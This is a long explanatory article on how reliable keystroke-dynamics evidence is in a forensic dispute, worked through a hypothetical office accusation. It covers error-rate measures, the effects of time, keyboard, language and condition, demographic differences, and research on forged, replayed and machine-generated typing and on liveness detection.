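At a false match rate of 0.1%, the system misses nearly two-thirds of genuine phone samples, a false non-match rate more than 19 percentage points higher than for desktop keyboards. The difference is much smaller at the equal error rate, where phone and desktop are only 0.28 points apart, so the equal error rate alone is a poor guide to how the system performs on phones at stricter settings.

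Comparisons with other biometrics can mislead in the same way. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) measured how seven existing face, voice, iris and fingerprint systems performed at strict thresholds. Three of its results appear below beside those for Type2Branch.

| System | Compares | EER | FNMR at 0.1% FMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type2Branch | Desktop typing | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| FaceNet | Faces | 3.9% | 8.6% |
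| ArcFace | Faces | 4.4% | 7.8% |
| SourceAFIS | Fingerprints | 6.1% | 13.6% |

Type2Branch has the lowest equal error rate of the four and by far the highest miss rate at the strict threshold. The tests used different people and conditions, so the table can't show which trait identifies people best. It does show that a lawyer could be badly wrong to infer from an equal error rate of 3.3% that typing identifies people as reliably as faces or fingerprints. Of the two face systems, FaceNet has the lower equal error rate, but ArcFace misses fewer people at the strict threshold.

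The same reversal happens among the keystroke systems. The leaders rank consistently across the different measures, but some teams below them do not, although Stragapede and colleagues describe the ranking as consistent. On phones, the U-CRISPER team had a lower equal error rate than the BioSense team (8.76% versus 11.83%), but at a 1% false match rate its system missed more same-person samples (67% versus 60%).

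An investigator who wants to rule people out instead needs a very low false non-match rate, and the equal error rate is a poor guide here too. The runner-up in the desktop test, from the VeriKVC team, had an equal error rate of 4.03%. If it were set to wrongly clear the true typist in only 1 in 1,000 same-person samples, it would match more than half of the different-person samples and so fail to clear most innocent people.

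The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, calls for error rates at stated thresholds, with a measure of uncertainty for each. Ahmed and Imtiaz recommend reporting the false non-match rate at a fixed false match rate first and giving the equal error rate as background. For Type2Branch on a desktop keyboard, that means reporting a false non-match rate of 11.96% at a false match rate of 1%, or 44.17% at 0.1%, along with the length and kind of text.

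An expert also has to quote the error rate for the right system and the right test. Across the eight desktop systems, the false non-match rate at 1% FMR ranged from 12% to 55%, so a laboratory that uses another program cannot rely on Type2Branch's figure. A single system can also have several published rates. *User Authentication on Remote Connections with Siamese Networks* quotes an equal error rate of 4.8% for TypeNet with 50 keystrokes, whereas TypeNet's rate in the desktop competition was 6.76%.

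González and colleagues give their own system's desktop figure as 3.25% in the abstract and 3.33% in the results. The second matches the competition's figure. Their conclusion also describes the 3.33% as the result with a single reference sample, although the competition averaged over five. Opposing counsel could seriously challenge an expert who repeated either error.

Random variation in the choice of test subjects is a much smaller concern than how closely the test resembles a forensic case. When the organisers repeated the random selection ten times, the standard deviation of the equal error rate was typically about a hundredth of the rate itself, or about 0.03 percentage points for a rate of 3.33%.

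### Why the 0.77% figure does not carry over to a case

Type2Branch's lowest error rates, 0.77% on desktop keyboards and 1.03% on phones, are averages of equal error rates calculated separately for each person. The scoring program chooses each person's threshold using that person's 10 same-person scores and 20 different-person scores, then counts the errors on those same 30 scores. The 3.33% and 3.61% figures come from one global threshold for everybody.

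Suppose the bookkeeper takes part in the test. Her own ten samples lie at distances between 0.6 and 1.1 from her references, and the nearest of the 20 samples from other people lies at 1.3. Any threshold between 1.1 and 1.3 separates the two groups perfectly, so her equal error rate is zero. If the front-desk recording lies at 1.2, whether it matches depends on where in that range the threshold is set. Her perfect test result doesn't help to choose the threshold, because every threshold in the range separates the samples from known typists equally well.

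The small number of scores for each person adds to the problem. With ten same-person scores, one miss gives an error rate of 10%, and with 20 different-person scores, one false match gives 5%. An average of 0.77% therefore means that the fitted threshold made no errors for most people, not that the system would wrongly match a given person 0.77% of the time. The organisers left out the per-person false non-match rate at 1% FMR because 20 scores are too few to set such a threshold.

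Personal thresholds are a sensible idea. An examiner could set one for the bookkeeper by comparing her reference samples with each other and with other people's typing, then test it on samples that were not used to set it. Stragapede and colleagues expect that tuning thresholds on people's reference samples could improve performance considerably. But five reference samples give only ten pairs from which to judge how much someone's typing varies, and the 0.77% figure does not measure how well thresholds set in advance would work. Until someone measures that for the system in question, the figures for the global threshold are the relevant ones.

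### Where the 98% identification rate comes from

The competition also reports a rank-1 rate, which is how often the correct sample comes first in a search. For Type2Branch it is 98.04% on desktop keyboards and 96.11% on phones. Each search covers 21 samples, one from the right person and 20 from others. Both rates are far above the roughly 5% expected from random guessing, but in a larger pool, more wrong samples would have a chance to score highest.

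The competition's task is to take one person's reference samples and find the sample that person typed in a pool of 21. The front-desk examiner has the reverse task of working out which of five people typed a given sample, so the competition may not be an adequate test of the examiner's method even though its pool is larger.

The difference matters because some people's typing is more variable than others'. In the competition, all 21 scores in a search use the same person's references, so that person's variability affects them all. At the front desk, each of the five scores would use a different person's references. An unusually variable typist could then rank first simply because their typing varies so much, as the colleague did in the "cash" example.

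The competition's pool also always contains the correct sample, so the 98% success rate doesn't measure how often the system would match the accusation to an innocent person if a visitor had typed it.

### What the test conditions left out

Each volunteer typed all 15 sentences in one sitting, on one device, with no required break between sentences. The questioned and reference samples were therefore typed minutes apart, probably in the same mood. In a dispute, the examiner may collect reference samples weeks after the message was typed, from someone who knows they are under suspicion.

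Same-person comparisons in this test always involve one keyboard and one browser, while different-person comparisons nearly always involve two machines. Since keyboards and clocks leave their own patterns in recorded times, a neural network could learn to recognise the equipment as well as the typist. The competition results don't show how much this improved accuracy. It would not help distinguish the five candidates at the front desk, because they all used the same keyboard. Stragapede and colleagues acknowledge that changing devices and the short time between samples might affect the results, but they chose to test as many people as possible rather than control for such factors.

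The typists also copied their sentences, whereas the accusation is probably free text, composed by the person typing it. González and colleagues say that no public collection of free text is large enough to train and test a model of this size, so copied sentences are a practical compromise. The impostors were all "zero-effort", meaning that they did not try to imitate anyone else's typing.

The volunteers were also unrepresentative of the public. They came from 163 countries, but most said they were from the United States, and about 68% were native English speakers. All were interested enough in typing to take an online test. An office where several people type in a second language differs from this group, and the competition gives no separate error rate for such a population.

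### How much difference the amount of text makes

The competition's samples are all short, so the best evidence on the effect of length comes from Ayotte and colleagues, who varied the amount of questioned typing from 10 to 200 pairs of consecutive key presses. They used the everyday typing of the 103 people whose computers ran Clarkson's keylogger, and a more controlled collection from the University at Buffalo, in which 148 people copied a speech, answered questions and did simulated office work. The table gives the equal error rates.

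| Key pairs in questioned sample | Everyday typing | More controlled typing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.1% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 17.7% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 12.3% | 8.0% |
| 100 | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| 200 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

Error rates fall as the amount of text grows, but with diminishing returns. In everyday typing, going from 10 pairs to 50 lowers the error rate by almost ten percentage points, while going from 100 to 200 lowers it by about two. If a disputed text is 100 characters long and half of it was pasted, the examiner can use only about 50 characters, and the expected equal error rate, based on these tests, is about 12% instead of 10%.

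Strict thresholds miss more genuine samples when the samples are short. With 20 key pairs of everyday typing, about the length of the message "He took the cash again", a threshold that held the false match rate to about 2% missed 76% of the genuine samples.

The results also depended on large reference profiles of 10,000 key pairs per person, which Ayotte and colleagues estimate would take about an hour of continuous typing to collect. They found that larger profiles helped less and less and that 1,000 pairs might be enough. Type2Branch had only about 250 characters of reference typing and still reached 3.33% on samples of about 50 characters, compared with 12.3% for 50 pairs of everyday typing. Part of that gap must come from the better algorithm, but the competition's typing was also much more uniform than people's typing over a working day.

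A better algorithm can reduce errors on some short samples. In *Recurrent neural network-based user authentication for freely typed keystroke data* (2018), a neural network kept the equal error rate to 7% or less with only 10 questioned keystrokes and 500 reference keystrokes, while the other methods exceeded 20%. Every method in that study improved with more questioned or reference keystrokes. Ayotte and colleagues later measured 22% with a similar amount of questioned text. An expert who wants to rely on ten keystrokes would therefore need to show that the lower figure holds for the kind of typing in the case.

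### Why the errors fall unevenly

Error rates can differ greatly between people, and an average doesn't show this. Stragapede and colleagues break down Type2Branch's accuracy, the percentage of match and non-match decisions that are correct, by age and sex. They use the threshold at which the overall false match and false non-match rates are equal.

| Age | Desktop, male | Desktop, female | Phone, male | Phone, female |
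|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–13 | 96.69% | 95.94% | 95.89% | 96.01% |
| 14–17 | 96.64% | 96.26% | 96.04% | 95.55% |
| 18–26 | 96.77% | 96.52% | 96.43% | 94.99% |
| 27–35 | 96.59% | 96.22% | 96.49% | 96.06% |
| 36–44 | 96.03% | 95.70% | 96.94% | 96.22% |
| 45–79 | 96.17% | 94.42% | 97.40% | 95.33% |

On desktop keyboards, the system's error rate was 5.58% for women aged 45 and over, about 1.7 times the 3.23% rate for men aged 18 to 26. On phones, error rates ranged from 2.60% for the oldest men to 5.01% for women aged 18 to 26. Accuracy was lower for women in almost every age group. Age had no consistent effect, since men's results improved with age on phones but not on desktop keyboards. The oldest groups were the smallest, with 296 people of each sex in the desktop test and 82 of each in the phone test.

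Accuracy combines the two kinds of error, so the table does not show whether older women were more often wrongly matched or wrongly cleared, a distinction that is crucial for an accusation. The organisers also compared the groups at the stricter threshold for a 1% false match rate, using several fairness indexes. Type2Branch was the most uneven of the eight systems on both kinds of device when measured by ratios between the highest and lowest group error rates, but the most even on desktop keyboards when measured by absolute differences. Stragapede and colleagues point out that ratios can become large when the error rates are very small. They consider the overall differences modest compared with those in face recognition, though not negligible.

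People of the same age or sex also tend to type slightly more alike. In the desktop test, Type2Branch gave pairs of different people similarity scores that were about 4% higher on average if they were in the same age group, and 3% higher if they were of the same sex. Half of the competition's impostors differed in both age group and sex from the person they were compared with. If the bookkeeper and her colleagues are all women in their fifties, the overall false match rate may slightly understate the rate among them.

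Much of the unevenness comes from how individuals type rather than from their age or sex. Under a global threshold, people whose typing varies a lot are more likely to fail to match their own samples. For a consistent typist with a common rhythm, many other people's samples may fall within the threshold and produce false matches. Type2Branch's penalty for unequal clusters can reduce these differences only up to a point. González and colleagues attribute this limit to natural differences in how much people's typing varies.

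A false match rate of 1% could therefore mean either that everyone faces a 1% risk, or that nine people in ten are never wrongly matched and the tenth is wrongly matched 10% of the time. The competition has only 20 different-person scores for each person, which is too few to identify that tenth person reliably. Someone with a true risk of 10% would still have about a 12% chance of getting through all 20 comparisons without a false match. To find out whether the bookkeeper is such a person, an examiner would have to compare her reference samples with typing from many more people.

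## What happens to the error rates when time, keyboard or task changes

Each volunteer in the competition typed everything in one sitting at one keyboard. In a real case, the police might ask the bookkeeper for reference samples seven weeks after the accusation and have her copy a page on a laptop in an interview room. The date, keyboard and task would all have changed, and she would probably be more nervous than she was that evening. Any of these changes could make two samples of her typing look less alike.

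### Seven weeks between samples

Template ageing is the rise in error as time passes between the reference samples and the questioned sample. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues measured it in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*. Once a week for eight weeks, 85 people typed the same 40 passwords four times each. The passwords were English words of 6 to 12 characters, many with altered characters, such as "brok3n".

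The researchers tested four methods: the scaled Manhattan distance, a recurrent network modelled on TypeNet, a gradient-boosted classifier (which combines many small decision trees) and a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern language models). They divided the typists into five groups of about 17, trained on three groups, set thresholds on the fourth and tested on the fifth, then rotated the groups. Each test therefore used only typists who were absent from the training data.

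For each test subject, the researchers compared reference samples from one week with typing from the same week or a later one. The impostors were the other people in the test group, typing the same password. The table gives the equal error rates.

| Method | Same week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 7 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 14.6% | 18.4% | 22.6% | 25.5% |
| Gradient-boosted classifier | 17.2% | 20.6% | 24.5% | 27.0% |
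| Scaled Manhattan distance | 21.0% | 24.2% | 28.3% | 33.1% |
| TypeNet-style network | 27.2% | 29.0% | 33.4% | 37.1% |

Every method got worse over time, and in all five test groups the error was higher after seven weeks than in the same week. Each extra week added an average of 1.7 percentage points to the chance of a wrong decision. For three of the four methods, the largest weekly rise came in the first week, so even a week's delay in obtaining samples reduces an examiner's accuracy. A better method starts with a lower error but still gets worse over time. The TypeNet-style network got worse slightly more slowly than the Manhattan distance, perhaps only because it was so inaccurate to begin with.

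At the longest gap, all the references had to come from the first week, so the methods had fewer of them. The smaller number of references explains only part of the rise in error. When Parkinson and colleagues allowed only one reference sample at every gap, the transformer's error still rose from 16.2% to 26.7%, and the Manhattan distance's from 28.9% to 36.5%.

At thresholds strict enough to hold the false match rate to 1%, the methods missed between 80% and 95% of genuine samples, averaged over all the gaps. At 0.1%, every method missed at least 93%.

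Parkinson and colleagues also set a new threshold for each gap, using other people's samples separated by the same gap. An examiner who applied a threshold chosen from same-day samples to samples seven weeks apart would probably do worse, mostly by making false non-matches. Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Study of Intra- and Inter-user Variance in Password Keystroke Dynamics* that this happens because people's typing drifts away from their own old samples, while other people's typing is unlikely to drift towards those samples. They cite an experiment with a four-digit PIN in which false non-matches rose considerably over time and false matches only slightly.

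If the reference samples are old and the threshold is unchanged, the bookkeeper is therefore more likely to be wrongly cleared than wrongly matched. If the examiner loosens the threshold to allow for ageing, the risk of wrongly clearing the bookkeeper falls, but the risk of a false match rises.

### Why a long message may age more slowly

These figures come from short passwords, so they do not transfer directly to long messages. A password contains only a few intervals, and a change in one or two can alter the whole score. In the same study, each additional character reduced the chance of error by about two percentage points.

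The errors were also high before any ageing. The scaled Manhattan distance started at 21.0%, whereas Killourhy and Maxion reported 9.6% for a Manhattan method on their own password. Parkinson and colleagues attributed the gap to differences in test design but could not say which mattered most. The week-to-week rise is therefore a better guide than the rates themselves.

Practice probably caused some of that rise. The seven-week comparison is between people's first week with an unfamiliar password and their last, when they had typed it many times. Ayotte and colleagues examined this effect in Killourhy and Maxion's recordings of 51 people, who typed ".tie5Roanl" 50 times in each of eight sessions. By the last session, they were typing it almost 30% faster.

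To find out which timings had changed, Ayotte and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation in a data set. For almost everyone, the gaps between "e" and "5" and between "5" and "R" contributed most. Common letter pairs were much steadier, and hold times contributed almost nothing. The researchers suggest that hold times may be especially useful when the only reference samples are old. But hold times are short, so they may contribute little to the total variation even if they change a lot in proportion to their length.

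The bookkeeper has typed words like "cash" and "manager" for years and is no longer learning them, so her timings for those words should drift less than those for a new password. Ayotte and colleagues describe a study of 30 Italian speakers over a year and a half. Using old profiles of their free text, the system had a false match rate of 1.84% and a false non-match rate of 6.67%. Thirty people are too few to be conclusive, but these error rates are far below those for passwords after seven weeks.

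Other free-text tests may not show the effect of ageing. If a researcher shuffles someone's sessions before dividing them into reference and test samples, some of the references will come from the same day as the test typing, or from later. Huang, Hou and Schuckers (2017) described their study of everyday typing as the first to evaluate keystroke dynamics with the data kept in time order. An expert who quotes an error rate for free text should therefore find out how far apart in time the reference and test samples were collected.

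### A different keyboard

*Shared Multi-Keyboard and Bilingual Datasets to Support Keystroke Dynamics Research* (Wahab, Hou and colleagues, 2022) reports the best test of a changed physical keyboard. Sixty people answered questions in their own words on four keyboards: a mechanical one with deep keys, an ergonomic one with the letters split into two angled halves, a cheap membrane one and a laptop's. Most returned about a week later to repeat the task. The researchers used about 1,800 keystrokes per keyboard from the first visit as references and tested 200-keystroke samples from the second.

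Error rates rose when the reference and test samples came from different keyboards. They were highest when laptop typing was tested against references from the other keyboards, with an equal error rate of up to 19%. With a neural network, the highest rate was 13.6%, for laptop typing tested against references from the ergonomic keyboard. Wahab and colleagues suspect that the keyboards' size and layout were mainly responsible. The 19%, like the competition's 0.77%, was calculated with a separate threshold for each person, so it is probably optimistic.

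The design may exaggerate the effect of the keyboard. People answered the same four questions on a given keyboard at both visits, but different questions on different keyboards. Same-keyboard comparisons therefore also had the same topics and probably many of the same words. People also used the keyboards in a fixed order, with the laptop last, when they may have been tired or bored.

In Parkinson and colleagues' study, participants switched from university computers to their own when a Covid-19 lockdown began in the fifth week. The switch added only about half a percentage point to the error. It was unplanned, so this was not a controlled comparison, and some people's new keyboards may have been much like their old ones. Still, the result suggests that changing keyboards does not always raise the error as much as the 19% figure implies.

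A keyboard mismatch can also point to the wrong person. Suppose the bookkeeper's references come from the front desk keyboard, where she often worked, while her colleagues' references come from their own laptops. The mismatch would make each colleague's typing look less like the questioned sample but would not affect hers. She could then be the closest match even if a colleague typed the message. A keyboard's electronics can contribute to this, as well as the feel of its keys. When Commuri and Maxion, in *Keystroke Dynamics - Lab vs Field Data*, simulated a keyboard that reported every 8 milliseconds for one person, 17 other people newly matched that person's profile.

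### From a phone to a tablet

If someone had typed the accusation on a tablet, an investigator might have many samples of the bookkeeper's typing on her phone but few on the tablet. Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues designed a system for this situation and tested it on 114 people who had used both kinds of device (*Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication*, 2026).

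For each person, the researchers trained a small neural network to map their phone timings to their tablet timings. They then used the network to convert more of that person's phone typing into an estimate of how they would have typed on the tablet. They trained a classifier on these estimates and real tablet samples to distinguish that person from others, and tested it on unseen tablet samples of 150 keystrokes.

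| System | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 14.2% |
| Converted phone typing only in the classifier's training | 22.1% |
| Phone typing added without conversion | 27.0% |
| Older method, DoubleType | 24.7% |
| Older method, Stratified Transfer Learning | 35.0% |

Conversion clearly helps, but it needs typing from the second device. Each person had an average of 45 samples per device, and the system used 60% of the tablet samples, or about 4,000 keystrokes for each person, for training and tuning. An investigator who had that much of the bookkeeper's typing on the right tablet could compare it directly with the message. Kaluarachchi and colleagues compared the full system only with other cross-device methods, so the 14.2% does not show how much the change of device reduced accuracy. The test also provides no direct evidence about moving between a touchscreen and the front-desk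 keyboard.

### A different task or setting

González and colleagues report that Type2Branch had an average equal error rate of 9.10% on Clarkson II, the collection of everyday typing from 103 people, compared with 0.77% in the competition. Both figures use a separate threshold for each person. The error rate was nearly twelve times as high on Clarkson II, even though the system had ten reference samples per person there instead of five.

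González and colleagues had also fine-tuned the network, training it further on typing from each new collection, and held back ten people for the test. Without fine-tuning, the error would probably have been higher. With only ten people, one person whose typing the system could not distinguish from other people's would have an error rate of 50% and add five percentage points to the average.

Error rates on the other collections were much lower, including 3.92% on one gathered in Buenos Aires and between 1.6% and 3.9% on three sets of essays and reviews. Clarkson II differs from them in several ways, so its 9.10% cannot be attributed to any one change. People wrote in whatever program they liked over several years, although each person kept to a single keyboard. The 9.10% is still the most relevant of these figures for the front desk, because the message was part of someone's ordinary use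 of a computer.

Whether people copy or compose text may matter less than one would expect. González and colleagues cite a 2012 comparison by Killourhy and Maxion as showing that the two tasks produce equivalent results in evaluations. The dataset from that work covers 20 people. Vertanen and Kristensson, in *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task*, found that people entered text only modestly more slowly when composing their own short messages than when copying.

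If error rates were equivalent for copying and composing, it would be reasonable to test a system on copied sentences, but not to compare a composed accusation with a copied page. A person's typing rhythm might be consistent within each task and still differ between them. For example, a bookkeeper copying a page for an officer pauses to look back at it, which she wouldn't do when writing a message of her own. It would be safer to ask her to compose the sample herself.

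In *Web-Based Benchmark for Keystroke Dynamics Biometric Systems*, Giot, El-Abed and Rosenberger (2012) found almost the same average error for logins and passwords that people chose themselves (19.9%) as for ones the researchers imposed (19.7%). Participants typed both on their own computers. Giot and colleagues suggest that the chosen passwords may have had no advantage because people had invented them for the experiment and did not type them every day.

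### The typist's hands, language and condition

An injury can change a person's typing far more than a few weeks can. *One-handed Keystroke Biometric Identification Competition* (Monaco, Perez and colleagues, 2015) used three online exams taken by 64 students. The students typed normally in the first exam, with only the left hand in the second and only the right in the third. Competitors received 500 keystrokes of each student's normal typing and had to identify who typed the other samples.

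The winning team identified 82.8% of the two-handed samples, 30.5% of the left-handed ones and 40.2% of the right-handed ones. With a scaled Manhattan distance, the figures were 61.1%, 6.2% and 9.5%. Random guessing among 64 people would be right less than 2% of the time, so one-handed typing kept some of the person's rhythm, but not enough to rely on. All 49 submissions failed to identify the same 49 of the 131 left-handed samples.

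The competitors also knew which hand each student had used. For the right-handed samples, the winners improved their result from 34.3% to 40.2% by using only keys on the right of the keyboard, where the fingers presumably moved more normally. The same approach made their left-handed results worse. In a real case, the examiner may not know that the typist had a bandaged wrist or was holding a telephone.

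Changing language has a smaller but still serious effect. Wahab and colleagues tested 26 people who were fluent in English and Chinese and used the same keyboard for both. With Chinese references, the equal error rate rose from 2% to 16% when the questioned typing was in English. With English references, it rose from 3.3% to 9.7% when the questioned typing was in Chinese. The researchers suggest that people may be more practised at typing in one of their languages, even if they speak both fluently. The study covered only one pair of languages, and text is entered very differently in each, so a pair such as French and English might show a smaller increase in errors. If the bookkeeper writes to her family in one language and to clients in another, the examiner should use the client e-mails as references.

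Fatigue is harder to quantify. Shanmugapriya and Padmavathi write that tired or sweaty hands can cause major differences in a person's typing over a single day, and that posture matters too. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) also lists fatigue among the causes of lower accuracy. Examiners therefore have good reason to ask about the typist's condition, but these general warnings give them no basis for adjusting a score.

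Stress and alcohol could also plausibly affect typing rhythm, and whoever typed the accusation may have been furious or drunk. But an expert who attributes a poor match to the typist's condition needs measurements from people in that condition. Otherwise, the expert could explain away any result that didn't support the accusation by saying the typist was upset.

### When fresh samples or retraining can help

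The usual reply is that new samples can restore a system's accuracy, and for logins the evidence for this is good. Ayotte and colleagues found that errors rose steadily over the next seven sessions when they used only the first session as a reference, but did not rise when they replaced the references after every session.

Updating a typing profile works because each new login comes soon after the previous one. But the accusation was typed on a single evening, and each new sample the bookkeeper gives is further from it in time. Ayotte and colleagues acknowledge that updating is useless if only old typing is available. An investigator has the reverse problem when all the available typing is too recent.

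The best reference samples would be recordings of her ordinary work from the same week, on the same keyboard. If monitoring software captured the accusation, it may have captured those samples too. The examiner would still need evidence, beyond the account name, of who typed each sample.

If no such recordings exist, the investigator can ask for new samples typed on the original keyboard, with the same recording software, in the same language and for a similar task. This removes several of the differences but not the gap in time. Collecting new samples may be impossible if the computer is no longer available, or if the person refuses or has since injured a hand.

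Retraining the system is another remedy, but it requires typing from many people. For the Clarkson II dataset, González and colleagues had up to 93 people available for fine-tuning after setting aside ten test subjects. Five employees could not provide a comparable amount of data, and if the examiner fine-tuned the system on the suspects' typing, nobody in the office would be left for a fair test.

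### When the suspect knows why they are typing

New samples are also weak evidence because the person giving them can change how they type. Typing unlike oneself is much easier than imitating a particular colleague, which would take skill and some knowledge of the colleague's rhythm. The one-handed results give an idea of how much a simple change can achieve, although those students were following instructions and not trying to deceive anyone. An officer in the room would notice someone typing with one hand, but might not notice slightly longer pauses.

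The effect on the score depends on the kind of change. In the "cash" example, the questioned gap between "s" and "h" was 160 milliseconds. The bookkeeper's references had a mean of 220 and a standard deviation of 30, so the scaled difference was 2.0. If she typed slowly but steadily for the police, her mean might rise to 320 with the same standard deviation. The difference would then be 5.3, and she would look less like the author. If she tried to disguise her typing by being erratic instead, with a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 90, the difference would fall to 1.0, and she would look more like the author whether or not she typed the message.

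Unusual typing in an interview room is poor evidence of guilt, because an innocent person may also type oddly from nerves or from trying too hard to type normally. The examiner can compare the new samples with typing from before the dispute, when the typist had no reason to disguise anything. A large difference would be a reason to set the new samples aside, though the time between samples or a different keyboard might also have caused it. Without earlier typing, the examiner may be unable to tell a careful disguise from an honest sample.

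## Forged, replayed and machine-generated typing

The error rates reported so far come from tests with zero-effort impostors, who don't try to imitate anyone's typing, so they describe only accidental matches. A forger who knows roughly how someone types can aim for the range of timings that the system accepts as that person's. A system that wrongly matches only 1 stranger in 1,000 could therefore still accept nearly every forgery.

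How hard it is to forge someone's typing depends on what the forger has. A person can practise the victim's rhythm at the keyboard. A program can replay a recording of the victim's typing, or generate new timings from statistics about typists in general or from recordings of the victim.

### A colleague who practises

In *I can be You*, Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013) asked 84 people to imitate another person's typing of an eight-character password. Each participant first typed the password 200 times in their own rhythm. A week later, they practised for at least half an hour with software that scored every attempt and showed where it differed from the target's average timings. The system they had to deceive used a scaled Manhattan distance.

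Practice at imitating a target's typing raised the false match rate from 24% to 63% for an easy password, "serndele", and from 20% to 42% for a harder one, "ths.ouR2". The 63% and 42% figures count only each person's best run of 20 attempts. Over all attempts, the rates after training were 47% and 29%, and the rise for the harder password could have been due to chance. Sixteen people got worse with practice. Tey and colleagues then chose 14 of the keenest and most able imitators and gave them more practice, a cash bonus and details of how much each of the target's timings usually varied. This group reached a false match rate of 99% on both passwords.

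One participant needed no training to imitate her target, because her ordinary typing passed for the target's more than 80% of the time. *Evaluating Behavioral Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* examined 16 datasets and found that such lasting resemblances are common in behavioural biometrics. A false match rate is calculated for strangers chosen at random, so it doesn't measure how often an accomplice chosen for typing like the victim would pass as the victim.

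The password experiment is weak evidence about whether someone could imitate another person's typing in a long message. Participants had to learn only 15 hold and flight times for an eight-character password, and they typed it hundreds of times. A colleague forging a 300-character accusation would have to keep up the bookkeeper's rhythm across about 600 hold and flight times. That is probably much harder, but the experiment did not measure this.

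### Replaying a recording

*Securing keystroke dynamics from replay attacks* warns that attackers who intercept someone's typing can replay it unchanged or with minor changes. The forger needs a recording of the victim typing the same text and a way to feed it into the computer or the log. A better comparison method does not protect against this, because the timings really are the victim's.

Replaying recorded keystrokes is a realistic threat to passwords, which people type repeatedly. It is a less likely explanation for the theft accusation, because the bookkeeper had presumably never typed that text before. A forger might have recordings of her typing her usual greeting and signature, but would have to produce the rest another way.

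An examiner can sometimes detect replayed typing by comparing it with earlier recordings. Nobody repeats hundreds of keystroke intervals to the millisecond, so an exact duplicate of an earlier recording is strong evidence of copying. If the forger has altered the timings slightly, the two recordings may still be much closer to each other than any two genuine samples of the person's typing.

### Timings from people in general

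In early tests of computer-generated typing, *Keystroke-Dynamics Authentication Against Synthetic Forgeries* (2010) found that a typing check withstood two series of simulated bots, though the data came from only 20 people.

Larger tests were less reassuring. Negi, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics*, studied a forger who knows a password but has never seen its owner type. They recorded nearly 600 people typing five common passwords, and generated forgeries from other people's typing of different words. The table shows how many accounts the forgeries got into with three of the nine methods tested.

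| Method | Equal error rate | Users passed on first try | Users passed within 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 9.7% | 25.8% | 56.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 9.0% | 10.2% | 80.6% |
| Neural network | 9.1% | 1.0% | 81.8% |

The equal error rates are nearly the same, but a single forgery was about 26 times as likely to succeed against the Manhattan distance as against the neural network. The Manhattan method used only the genuine user's typing, while the other two methods also used samples from other people. The forger's first attempt roughly matched an average typist's timing, which is close enough to many people's timing to pass when the method has no samples from others for comparison.

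The first-try column is the relevant one for a disputed message, because someone who forges an accusation sends it once and never learns how it scored, while a thief at a login page can keep trying. First tries can succeed much more often than that column shows. In Killourhy and Maxion's recordings of 51 people, they succeeded against 53% to 65% of users when the forger had other people's typing of the same password and the verification method used only the genuine user's typing.

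### Timings from the victim

A forger can imitate someone's typing from a small stolen sample. Rahman (2013) collected free text from 50 people and found equal error rates of 10% to 15% with ordinary impostors. Rahman then tested 10,000 forgeries per person, generated from stolen timings, and concluded that they made the pass rates for ordinary impostors meaningless. *Snoop-Forge-Replay Attacks on Continuous Verification With Keystrokes* (Rahman, Balagani and Phoha, 2013), a related paper, reported that all four comparison methods tested were vulnerable. The attack worked with as few as 20 to 100 stolen keystrokes, or one or two lines of text.

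González (2021), in *Dataset for Towards Liveness Detection in Keystroke Dynamics*, tested forged typing against a system designed to detect it. The best forgeries passed about 15% of the time when generated from the target's own typing, but only 1% to 2% of the time when generated from the general population's. Neural networks can also learn a person's free-text rhythm, an approach proposed in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack* (2022).

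An investigator therefore needs to know who could have obtained recordings of the bookkeeper's typing. The monitoring log that provides the best reference samples would also be the best source for a forger. Forgery is a more serious possibility if one of the four colleagues administers the monitoring software than if none of them could open the log.

### Telling a person from a program

Liveness detection tries to establish whether a live person produced the typing. A simple version looks at how much the gaps between keys vary, using the coefficient of variation:

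δ = σ / μ

Here μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation. A program that presses keys at nearly regular intervals has a low δ, while a person who pauses and speeds up has a high one.

Some developers have proposed such checks to detect students who submit AI-written essays. In the January 2026 study, Condrey tested them on 13,000 typing sessions from 1,060 people. Condrey trained five classifiers to distinguish these sessions from crude machine typing, with gaps of 30 to 80 milliseconds. The average δ was 0.99 for people and 0.15 for the machine, and the classifiers separated the two perfectly. Condrey then tested the classifiers on 2,000 forged sessions with more human-like timings, produced by three methods. They labelled at least 99.8% of the forgeries from each method as human.

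Those classifiers had not been trained on such forgeries, so the result shows that a naive check fails but doesn't establish how well the best one would perform. When Condrey applied a stricter threshold, requiring a δ of at least 0.80, no more than 3.5% of the forgeries from the two simpler methods passed, but 59% of those from a neural network still did. That threshold also rejected 16.3% of the genuine human sessions.

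The forgeries behind the 99.8% figure only had to look like somebody's typing, not like a particular person's, so a lawyer would be wrong to quote it as the chance of successfully impersonating the bookkeeper.

In *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk* (April 2026), Lotto, Marchiori and Conti trained detectors on a wider range of forgeries. They were interested in USB devices that pose as keyboards and type commands by themselves. The criminal group FIN7 has mailed company employees such devices, which installed malware when plugged in.

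Lotto and colleagues used twelve methods to make artificial versions of 18,816 human typing sessions, keeping the same keys but changing the timings. The detectors received only hold and flight times. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine sample as more machine-like than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

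With 70 keystrokes and training on a mixture of four forgery methods, the detector's AUC was above 0.9 for nine of the twelve methods, 0.887 for another and about 0.71 for the remaining two, although one of those two was in the training mixture. Both were fairly simple, and the neural-network forgeries were easier to detect. The AUC was at least 0.887 for all five methods that used the imitated person's own timings. A forgery that passes a comparison with the bookkeeper's samples may therefore still fail a check for machine typing.

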